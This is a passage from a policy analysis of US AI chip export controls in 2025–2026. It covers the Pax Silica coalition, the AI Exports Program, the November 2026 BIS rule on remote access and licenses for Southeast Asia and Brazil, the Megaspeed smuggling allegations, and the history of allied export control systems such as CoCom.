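SK Hynix has already faced conflicting American demands. Its subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in upstate New York to make NAND storage chips, partly using expected profits from expanding its plant in Dalian, China. SK Hynix could not get American licenses to send more equipment to Dalian, and Solidigm canceled the New York plants. AI chip production is limited by a different type of memory, so the cancellation does not worsen that bottleneck. But because of the equipment controls, the United States lost the kind of investment that its tariffs are supposed to attract.

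## Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

South Korea faced these tariff threats even though it was a founding member of Pax Silica, the American-led group for cooperation on AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, led the group's launch in December 2025. Some members make chips or chipmaking machines, while others have minerals, ports, energy or money to invest. The Trump administration also created the American AI Exports Program to help American companies sell chips, AI models and services abroad as a package. Neither Pax Silica nor the export program gives allied countries a right to buy chips, so their value to allies depends mostly on later US decisions.

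### Who signed, and when

Published lists of the founders differ. The Hudson Institute (2026) names seven governments that signed the Pax Silica Declaration on December 12, 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) gives the same seven. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* counts eleven founders.

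Much of the confusion seems to come from treating everyone at the launch as a signatory. *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, a note by Heidlage and Kolluru for their consulting firm's clients, says that the Netherlands, Israel and the Emirates took part without signing. That fits with the Netherlands and the Emirates both joining in 2026. For Israel, Hudson's list is probably the better guide, since Hudson published it for an event with the official who led the signing. The copy of the declaration on the Lithuanian government's website has no names on it, so it doesn't help settle who signed.

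| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | United States, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| February to May 2026 | India, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines, Greece, Norway |
| June 2026 | European Union, Germany, Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama and two others |

Greece's date is also disputed. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says Greece joined in June with the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* already lists it as a signatory in April. The member count supports the earlier date, because Norway became the 15th member in May, according to Doolpa's *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member* (2026), and the known members add up to 15 only if Greece is included.

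The State Department named ten new signatories in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That brought the total to 25, which matches ITIF's figure for August. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine new parties, probably because it leaves out the EU. The European Commission signed for the EU as a whole on June 25, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

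Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is not a formal signatory. It endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, according to the Italian outlet Startmag. Bean counts 26 participants, including Taiwan, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Some reports give a total of 27, which Taiwan's inclusion alone would not explain.

### What the members agreed to

In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the governments state what they recognize, believe, encourage, seek and intend, but they do not commit to any specific action by a specific date. The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026).

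The members come closest to promising compute when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The United States also used "endeavor" in its 2025 chip promise to the EU. A government that made only a halfhearted effort would be hard to accuse of breaking such a promise. The members also did not define "trusted partner."

In the declaration, members only acknowledge the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, and the phrase "export controls" does not appear. The Dutch, Japanese and American governments therefore keep their own export control lists, and one member can still sell China a machine that another restricts. The declaration also does not mention China. *US forms Pax Silica with allies*, an agency report on the launch in Lokmat Times, describes an intention to keep technology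 from "countries of concern," but the declaration does not use that phrase.

On November 15, 2026, ten governments went somewhat further in the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists them as the seven founders plus Qatar, the Emirates and India. They defined what they want to protect and proposed five working groups on pro-innovation policy, AI use in major industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security.

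Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the two protected categories. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile buyer a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

| Subject | December 2025 declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
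|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Cooperation on enforcing each member's own policies | Stronger enforcement of national policies |
| Investment screening | An intention to enhance "investment security" | Concern about hostile buyers acquiring sensitive technology |
| Supply chain security | Fewer "excessive dependencies" and more partnerships | Shared definitions and proposed working groups |
| Access to technology | An endeavor to give trusted partners access | Recognition that access should benefit both sides |

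Every entry in the table is an intention or a principle. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or a binding system for restricting exports to China. The definitions would also be hard to turn into controls as written, because a customs officer can check whether a chip's total processing performance reaches 4,800 but not whether a component creates undue economic leverage.

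European governments objected to this vagueness before the signing. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries worried about unclear definitions and their freedom to regulate. They also disagreed with American officials over the term "superintelligence," which the State Department has begun to use in place of "AI." No EU member was among the ten signatories. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, according to 凤凰网. But ten days after the ceremony, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still described the signatories as the United States and nine others.

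The missing signatures matter most for chipmaking equipment. Without the Netherlands and Germany, a working group on technology security would lack the governments that oversee ASML and its main German suppliers.

### Projects and money

Helberg calls Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" in Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). So far, most Pax Silica projects have only been announced.

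| Project | American money announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund, for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains | $250 million | An intention announced in March 2026, with no confirmed spending |
| Silicon Highway, for checking cargo, starting in Panama | Up to $50 million | Applications closed in August, with no confirmed award by mid-November |
| Foundry School, a training program with Stanford University | No separate figure | Announced in June |
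| Industrial and data center hub in the Philippines | No separate figure | Proposed, with large protests against it |

The State Department also hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds to the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full sum would equal a sixteenth of the cost of SK Hynix's planned packaging plant in Indiana. A fund of that size could help pay for a minerals refinery or a feasibility study, but not for a leading chip plant.

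The cargo project is the furthest along and the most relevant to chip controls. At the June summit, Helberg announced Pax Pass, a platform to speed up the movement of AI supply chain goods, starting in Panama. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the United States committed $50 million at the same summit. In August, the State Department invited bids for what appears to be the same scheme under the name Silicon Highway. Companies would attach cryptographic proof of a shipment's contents, software would check it against customs and shipping records, and cargo that passed would clear faster.

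This could make diversion harder if AI chips traveled by such a route, since a smuggler would have to falsify several records consistently. It would not stop a buyer from reselling chips after a legitimate delivery. Bidders had eight days between the announcement and the deadline, and the public listing gave the program's estimated total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times notes that the $0 figure doesn't prove the money was unavailable. It also asks how a company could correct an error or challenge its exclusion from the faster lane.

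The Philippine hub would cover roughly 4,000 acres. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people were protesting against the hub as officials signed the San Francisco Declaration. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* discusses what the Philippines might gain from membership, but any gains will depend on whether the government can get the hub built.

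### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the exports program through Executive Order 14320 on July 23, 2025, ten weeks after his administration announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule. The order directs the Commerce Department to seek proposals for "full-stack" export packages, which combine:

- AI chips and servers, with data storage, cloud services and networking;
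- systems for preparing and labeling data;
- AI models;
- security measures for the models and systems;
- applications for particular uses, such as health care, education or farming.

For example, a foreign health ministry might get Nvidia chips in a local data center run by Microsoft, an OpenAI model, and software that uses the model to read X-rays. Bundling these layers helps a customer that lacks the engineers to assemble a system. It is less attractive to a government that wants American chips but prefers its own cloud companies and models, as the EU increasingly does.

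A group of companies submitting a proposal must name the countries it wants to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and state what federal help it wants. The commerce secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the White House science adviser.

A chosen package becomes a priority for American economic diplomacy. A group of officials under the secretary of state can coordinate loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance, and feasibility studies. This support would matter most to countries where AI data centers are hard to finance. Germany needs an American loan guarantee less, and the order doesn't entitle any buyer to earlier delivery from Nvidia.

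The packages must also comply with American export controls, so a chosen package may still need a license. A Saudi buyer could receive financing through the program and still have to wait for BIS to approve the chip exports.

The Commerce Department approved large chip exports to the Gulf companies G42 and Humain in November 2025, while it was still collecting public comments on how to run the program, so those approvals did not result from it. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, American officials announced a National Champions Initiative, which would let companies from partner countries contribute to the packages. That could make the program more useful to allies with strong suppliers of their own, such as South Korea. The order sets deadlines for opening the program and submitting proposals but none for delivering chips, so the number of packages chosen would be a poor measure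 of what foreign customers have received.

### A flexible group or an unclear one?

Supporters of Pax Silica see its loose structure as an advantage because, unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, it does not require unanimity. If the San Francisco Declaration had required every member's consent, European objections could have blocked it. Instead, ten governments signed and left the others free to join later.

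The group is also organized by what its members can contribute. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region controls over 65 percent of the world market, so no country can secure the whole chain by itself. Helberg similarly told the Financial Times that the technology for designing a chip, the machines for making it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. In Elcano's account, the Emirates bring sovereign wealth, Singapore brings finance and logistics, and British start-ups raised as much venture capital in 2025 as those of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain combined.

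Bean agrees with critics that Pax Silica has real weaknesses, including the lack of binding commitments and the absence of Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. That may be right, given how few alternatives exist, but it is more an argument for improving the group than evidence that the group already works.

CEPA criticized the unclear criteria for joining and the absence of Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany at the launch. The Netherlands and Germany have since signed, and Taiwan has endorsed the principles, which largely resolves the complaint about missing manufacturers. But the criticism of the criteria is now more justified. Elcano attributed India's initial exclusion to its lack of leading-edge chip capabilities, yet India joined in February 2026, far too soon for its industry to have caught up. By June the group also included Kazakhstan and Costa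 Rica, which do not make leading AI chips either.

Each newcomer can offer something, such as Panama's canal or Chile's minerals. But almost any country could qualify by that standard, and Canada, with its minerals and abundant electric power, would be an obvious choice. Political alignment probably matters as much as industrial capability. The Carnegie Endowment notes that some observers expected a "club" whose members could control critical points in the chip supply chain. It argues that the State Department always cared more about AI, pointing out that "semiconductors" appears only once in the declaration. That broader purpose helps explain the wide membership, but it also makes agreement on specific chip controls less likely.

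Members have also come under pressure to choose sides. In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity that favors growth over strict regulation. By August the State Department had prepared a letter telling those countries to choose between the American-led coalition and a competing Chinese framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). That demand is hard to reconcile with a flexible group in which each country cooperates where it can.

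Chinese critics describe the project as exclusionary. Ding Chun, a European studies scholar at Fudan University, told the state newspaper Global Times that Europe might be forced to buy more American technology at the expense of its own industry. The Chinese government has an obvious interest in discouraging membership, but Tao also cites a Euronews report that France described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe." The declaration cannot compel purchases, so pressure to buy American is more likely to come through trade deals like the one the EU made in 2025.

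Doubts about American reliability are harder to answer. CEPA argued that "America First" offers partners little reassurance. The Elcano Royal Institute was more optimistic on one point: it expected allies, which help build the supply chain, to have priority in a disruption over clients, which only buy from it. American rules have not given allies that priority, because the January 2026 rule on sales to China protects only American orders.

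### Has membership improved anyone's access to chips?

Most members had little to gain in licensing, because their companies could already import AI chips without an American license. Membership could still have brought them faster deliveries or protection against future restrictions, but the declarations provide for neither.

Members that already needed licenses are a better test of whether membership helps countries get export approval. The Emirates joined in January and received their export upgrade in July. Membership may have helped the Emirati government make its case, but Emirati support in the war with Iran is a more direct explanation. Washington had also approved the first large shipment for G42 before Pax Silica existed.

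Signing the declaration does not exempt Kazakhstan from the license requirements that apply to much of Central Asia. If BIS later eased those requirements for Kazakhstan without a separate bargain, that would be better evidence that membership brings benefits than the Gulf agreements provide.

Qatar is the strongest example so far. On November 23, 2026, eight days after Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department announced its chip deal with the country. The timing suggests a connection, but the deal was bilateral and had its own security terms. Singapore joined Pax Silica a month before Qatar and signed the declaration on the same day, yet in November it became subject to a new American license requirement for AI chips.

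## The November 2026 license rule for Southeast Asia and Brazil

On November 16, 2026, the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, BIS announced that most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need an American license to receive AI chips. The rule also restricts chips for any overseas data center that rents a large amount of compute to Chinese companies. It took effect on November 19 and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

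### Renting chips that China could not import

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could often use them remotely. A Malaysian company would buy the chips, install them near Kuala Lumpur and rent them to a company such as Alibaba, whose engineers would log in from Hangzhou.

The legal basis for such rentals predated the chip controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover computing power supplied over a network. BIS repeated that view in 2014. It later made an exception for military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, but ordinary commercial training remained legal.

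Since November 2023, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have needed a license to receive AI chips, whatever country they are in. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). It did, but BIS did not confirm this until May 31, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). For about a year, exporters had some reason to doubt whether a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia needed a license for its chips.

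The rental business was potentially very large. ByteDance was expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia. At the power use per chip implied by Humain's plans, that would be enough for about 200,000 GB300s, which would have well over twice as much compute as all the Nvidia chips that Washington approved for G42 and Humain in November 2025. The actual number of GB300s is probably lower, because ByteDance also needs ordinary servers and may use older chips.

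### The Megaspeed case

Smuggling is a separate problem, because the chips physically go to China and the sale was already illegal. The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power from its data centers. American officials suspect it of passing chips on to China.

Megaspeed allegedly channeled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and adds that some of those chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

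At $30,000 per chip, $7.5 billion would buy 250,000 chips. That is close to the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (290,000 H100-equivalents), so the allegation either covers a large share of all smuggled compute or includes chips that were not smuggled. Some of the chips may have stayed in Southeast Asia, with Chinese companies using them remotely, which would not have been smuggling.

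Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials who were trying to trace chips bought by Megaspeed, at the FBI's request, raided the company's Indonesian subsidiary. Ang relays a Straits Times report that they found unused server racks with the graphics processors missing. This suggests that the chips were never installed there, but it doesn't show where they went.

Singapore is investigating whether companies, including Megaspeed, made false declarations when buying servers. Its home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests, especially in another case involving the American server maker Supermicro (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). On November 16, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the two governments had agreed to keep communicating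 about both cases (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026). If Singapore's complaint is fair, smugglers benefited from poor cooperation as well as from gaps in the law.

The case became front-page news in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia had reinstated him by November 26, according to *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (Bonifacic, 2026).

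BIS issued the rule within days of the resignation. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes a Commerce Department scrambling to show that it was acting after reports that it had ignored smuggling. President Trump was also leaving for China, where he was due to meet President Xi Jinping on November 19. According to the story, he often threatens technology restrictions before such meetings.

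The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before. BIS still has to process the applications.

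### The worldwide license requirement for data centers

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to send AI chips to an overseas data center if it knows that the data center will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The requirement applies to data centers in every country, including close allies.

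BIS tied the license requirement to the chip and to how the data center uses it, without declaring that renting out a chip is an export. The Wiley alert therefore describes the rule as narrowing the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

The requirement can also apply after delivery. If a German data center imports chips for local customers and later rents them to Alibaba, its owner or operator needs a license for the change of use. This holds even if the owner bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with Nvidia. Building the chips into a foreign server does not avoid the requirement, because BIS has ruled out the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

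"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. In chips, that is:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s; or
- 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s.

Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so three full racks exceed the threshold. The threshold is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single company in the middle group import each year without a license.

A Chinese start-up could use 760 H100s for useful research but not to train a leading model. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would take more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training computation at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights.

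BIS adds up the compute at "linked data centers," which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at a data center in Johor. The rule does not apply because they total about 11 million TPP. If the company rents another 700 at a linked site in Singapore, the total is about 22 million and the operator needs a license. If the sites are not linked, each rental apparently stays below the threshold.

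Separate sites are a poor substitute for one large cluster for training a model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. They work much better for running a finished model, since each user's request can go to a different site. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips from each of a dozen unrelated operators and serve millions of users. BIS could try to stop this by arguing that the customer's own software links the sites. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

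The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems," such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on such a system. But the same chips can also train a language model. To tell the difference, an operator would have to know what its customer's software was doing, and many cloud companies promise their customers not to look.

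BIS will decide applications case by case. In January, it kept a presumption of denial for H200s going to a Chinese company's own data center in a third country. A Chinese company may therefore get a more favorable review if it rents H200s in Malaysia than if it owns them there. The difference makes some sense, because the owner of rented chips can cut off the customer, while chips the Chinese company owns are hard to take back.

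### The 90-day deadline

Data centers that were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions." The immediate risk for an operator that misses the deadline is losing access to new chips, which is a serious penalty because the industry replaces its hardware every few years.

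The operator has to obtain the license by then, not just apply for it. Microsoft and OpenAI waited months for licenses to bring chips into the Emirates, even with a presumption of approval. An operator that applied in December could miss the deadline through no fault of its own.

BIS issued an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, so BIS will have about four weeks to read them and revise the rule before the deadline for existing rentals. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators facing such a claim could presumably cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

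### The license requirement for five countries

The other main part of the rule requires a license to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, regardless of who will use them. BIS requires the license because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

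The license rule excludes buyers that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there. Stan reports that the exclusion requires a monthly report, which Morrison Foerster says the exporter has to file. The exclusion doesn't apply to the worldwide rule on Chinese customers, so Microsoft still needs a license to rent ByteDance 1,000 H100s in Malaysia.

| Owner and location of the data center | Main customer | License because of the country? | License because of the customer? |
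|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No | No |
| Microsoft in Malaysia | ByteDance, 1,000 H100s | No | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Yes | No |
| German company in Malaysia | German carmaker | Yes | No |
| German company in Germany | German carmaker | No | No |
| German company in Germany | ByteDance, 1,000 H100s | No | Yes |

A German or Japanese cloud company can import AI chips freely at home but, unlike its American competitors, needs a license when it builds in Singapore (fourth row). The AI Diffusion Rule was more generous in this respect, because it let companies from 18 partners apply for the same worldwide approval as American ones.

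Small local buyers may also be worse off than under the Diffusion Rule, which would have let a university in Singapore buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. BIS appears to have removed that exception along with most of the others, so the university would now need a license to buy even one.

The rule also affects local chip designers. Under an earlier rule, a factory that makes an advanced chip must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip unless there is an accepted reason to think otherwise. BIS now accepts fewer reasons when the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. A Malaysian start-up may have more trouble getting TSMC to make its design, even if the chip is for cars.

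BIS threatens governments that "tolerate evasion." The United States could restrict imports from such a country, extend license requirements, downgrade its status in the export control system, or put its companies on the Entity List. The threat covers all countries, including those with no license requirement today.

### What is left of the AI Diffusion Rule

Until November, the regulations formally required a license to send AI chips to any country, and German and Polish buyers relied on BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the requirement. The November rule removed the worldwide requirement, the control on model weights and several license exceptions. It restored the older list of countries for which exporters need a license and added the five new ones.

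BIS kept two pieces: the exception for companies that develop, produce or store chips and servers, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

The most controversial parts of the Diffusion Rule, the tiers and the national caps on compute, are gone. But BIS has kept the legal mechanisms that a future administration could use to bring back something similar, and the secretary can fairly easily add countries to the list one at a time.

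### The first effects

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The manufacturers told customers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026), an AFP report, lists the same four countries but not Brazil.

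Some interruption was inevitable because new shipments to the five countries needed a license at once, apart from a 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way. The 90 days apply only to existing rentals to Chinese companies. But the halt, as reported, had no exception for American buyers. If Nvidia also stopped shipping to Microsoft's data centers in Malaysia, it went further than the rule required, perhaps because it was not yet sure how to prove that a buyer qualified for the exclusion.

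seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), an automated summary of the Financial Times article, adds that executives described the licensing process as "chaos" because they had received no guidance. It also reports that a Singapore cloud company had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, but that about $500 million in bank credit had been withheld. A bank has good reason to hesitate when the borrower's main customer may become illegal to serve in February.

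These two effects come from different parts of the rule. The credit problem concerns a rental to a Chinese company, which the worldwide requirement is meant to limit. The shipping halt also affects hospitals, banks and universities with no Chinese customers.

According to the same summary, $104 billion of Nvidia's 2025 revenue went through its Singapore subsidiary, 72 percent more than a year earlier. That figure greatly overstates what Nvidia might lose, because it counts sales by the subsidiary that handled them, not by where the chips ended up, and Epoch AI estimates that only about 18 percent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. Nvidia can probably also sell many of the delayed chips elsewhere, but companies cannot move the data centers they have built in Johor and Singapore.

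### How the governments responded

None of the four Southeast Asian governments openly rejected the rule, and Singapore responded most carefully. Its digital and trade ministries said they were discussing the rule with American officials, including how to "facilitate trusted access" for Singapore companies. They added that they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls (AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026)). This is consistent with the foreign minister's 2025 remark that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce such controls, but the emphasis is different.

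On November 18, CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to work on arrangements for continued trusted access to American technology. They had not announced any terms.

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was "prepared" for the rule, did not want Thailand to be a hub for sending chips on to China, and would look more closely at data centers. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect their operations and investments. On November 13, three days before the announcement, Malaysia began checking with customs officials whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country and, if so, whether this was legal.

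Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific operations of the American data center company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was still interim. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) feared that the rule would hurt the region's reputation and AI plans, but also saw a chance to tighten oversight.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, praised the rule for closing loopholes and said that the best American AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). That is true of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but since January BIS has been willing to license H200s for Alibaba in China, and a university in Singapore now needs a license for the same chip.

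### Controlling countries or controlling customers

BIS calls the worldwide requirement a "logical extension" of its existing controls, which is hard to dispute. If it is dangerous for a Chinese company to train a model on 10,000 Nvidia chips in Shanghai, it is about as dangerous for the company to do the same in Johor. The requirement also treats allied and American data centers abroad alike. Its main inconsistency is that it concerns overseas data centers, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips in Texas without triggering it.

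The case for adding a country-wide license requirement is that a rule about customers depends on buyers answering honestly. A smuggler will deny having Chinese customers, and an exporter that believes the denial lacks the "knowledge" that triggers the license requirement. Under a country-wide requirement, BIS learns the buyer's name, the order and the number of chips before anything ships. In the Megaspeed case, BIS could have compared each order with the data centers meant to receive the chips, and might have asked why a site in Indonesia was still empty.

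It is less certain that BIS would have asked, because it has few enforcement staff. Licensing every shipment to five countries will produce many routine applications, and reviewing them will take time that officials could spend looking for new shell companies. Smugglers can also move to a sixth country. The secretary can add that country to the rule, but only after someone notices the move.

The five countries don't all present the same risk. The public allegations about Megaspeed involve Singapore and its neighbors, not Brazil. Many companies buy goods through Singapore, a financial and trading center, for use elsewhere. That makes it attractive to smugglers, but it also means that a bank or hospital there has little in common with the companies under investigation.

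There is a security argument for exempting American companies. American courts can reach them and they have a great deal to lose, so a company like Microsoft is unlikely to ship servers secretly to China. But the location of a company's headquarters is an imperfect guide to its trustworthiness. One of Singapore's investigations involves servers from Supermicro, an American company, although an investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing. A rule designed only for security would probably also have exempted large, well-supervised companies from Japan or Germany, and let Singaporean companies earn the same exemption.

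As written, the rule gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over every competitor in the five countries. A Malaysian bank can still rent compute from Microsoft the same day, but a Malaysian cloud company that wants the bank's business has to wait for a BIS license. The country therefore keeps some access to AI. If licenses take months, more of the compute in Southeast Asia will belong to American companies, which helps American exports and gives Washington more control. That shift also strengthens the complaint, common since the Diffusion Rule, that the United States uses security rules to protect its own industry.

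Singapore has a particular grievance because it lost its license-free access eleven months after helping to found Pax Silica, while the Emirati company G42 had been able to import AI chips without a license since July. Other governments may reasonably conclude that a separate deal with Washington is worth more than membership in the group.

A better-targeted rule would keep the worldwide requirement on Chinese customers, exempt small orders in the five countries, and let BIS approve reliable local and allied companies in advance. BIS could use its existing validated end-user system for these approvals and ask for proof that chips are still where the buyer installed them. The exemption would allow some additional smuggling through small orders, which was already a weakness of the Diffusion Rule.

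"Trusted access" for Singapore could be something like this. If so, Malaysia and Thailand will presumably ask for the same terms, and American officials will again be negotiating with one government at a time, which Carnegie expected to overwhelm them.

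## Proposals for a joint export control system among allies

In November 2026, the US government alone decided buyers in which additional countries needed a license for AI chips, and each affected government then had to seek its own terms. In a joint system, allied governments would agree on the rules and share the work of enforcing them. Western governments ran such a system during the Cold War, and researchers have proposed several versions for chips.

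### Why one supplier's controls fail

In a hypothetical case, countries A and B each have a company that makes the same chipmaking machine. Chinese chipmakers want 100 machines a year and buy 50 from each company, and each company earns $1 million per machine. If one company stops selling to China, the other can expand to supply 90. If both stop, China can make only 20 itself. Each government believes that every machine China goes without is worth $1 million to its own security.

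| Who refuses to sell | Machines China gets | A's profit plus security gain | B's profit plus security gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | $50 million | $50 million |
| A alone | 90 | $10 million | $100 million |
| Both | 20 | $80 million | $80 million |

If A alone refuses to sell to China, it gives up $50 million in profit to keep out just 10 machines, because B's company takes over most of A's sales. If both refuse, they keep out 80 machines, and each is $30 million better off than if both had kept selling. But once A has stopped, B can raise its total from $80 million to $100 million by secretly resuming sales. The agreement will last only if A can detect this and impose a penalty that outweighs B's gain.

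The example fits etching and deposition machines fairly well, because American companies compete with Tokyo Electron, but it fits AI chips less well. Nvidia has no allied competitor of similar size, so Washington can withhold the best chips largely by itself. It still needs allies to keep machines and memory from Chinese chipmakers, and to catch companies that pass Nvidia's chips on to China.

### CoCom

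The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) coordinated Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Just Security describes it as a voluntary, informal arrangement between the United States and 16 allies. Its members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear materials and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), updated them periodically and coordinated their licensing.

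CoCom worked by consensus. A government that wanted to allow the sale of a listed item generally had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could block it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States blocked most exceptions for Soviet buyers through the 1980s.

CoCom's members enforced its rules themselves, and some did so poorly. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg used false paperwork to sell the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom learned of the sale only when an employee of a Japanese trading company reported it in 1985. The members disbanded CoCom on March 31, 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

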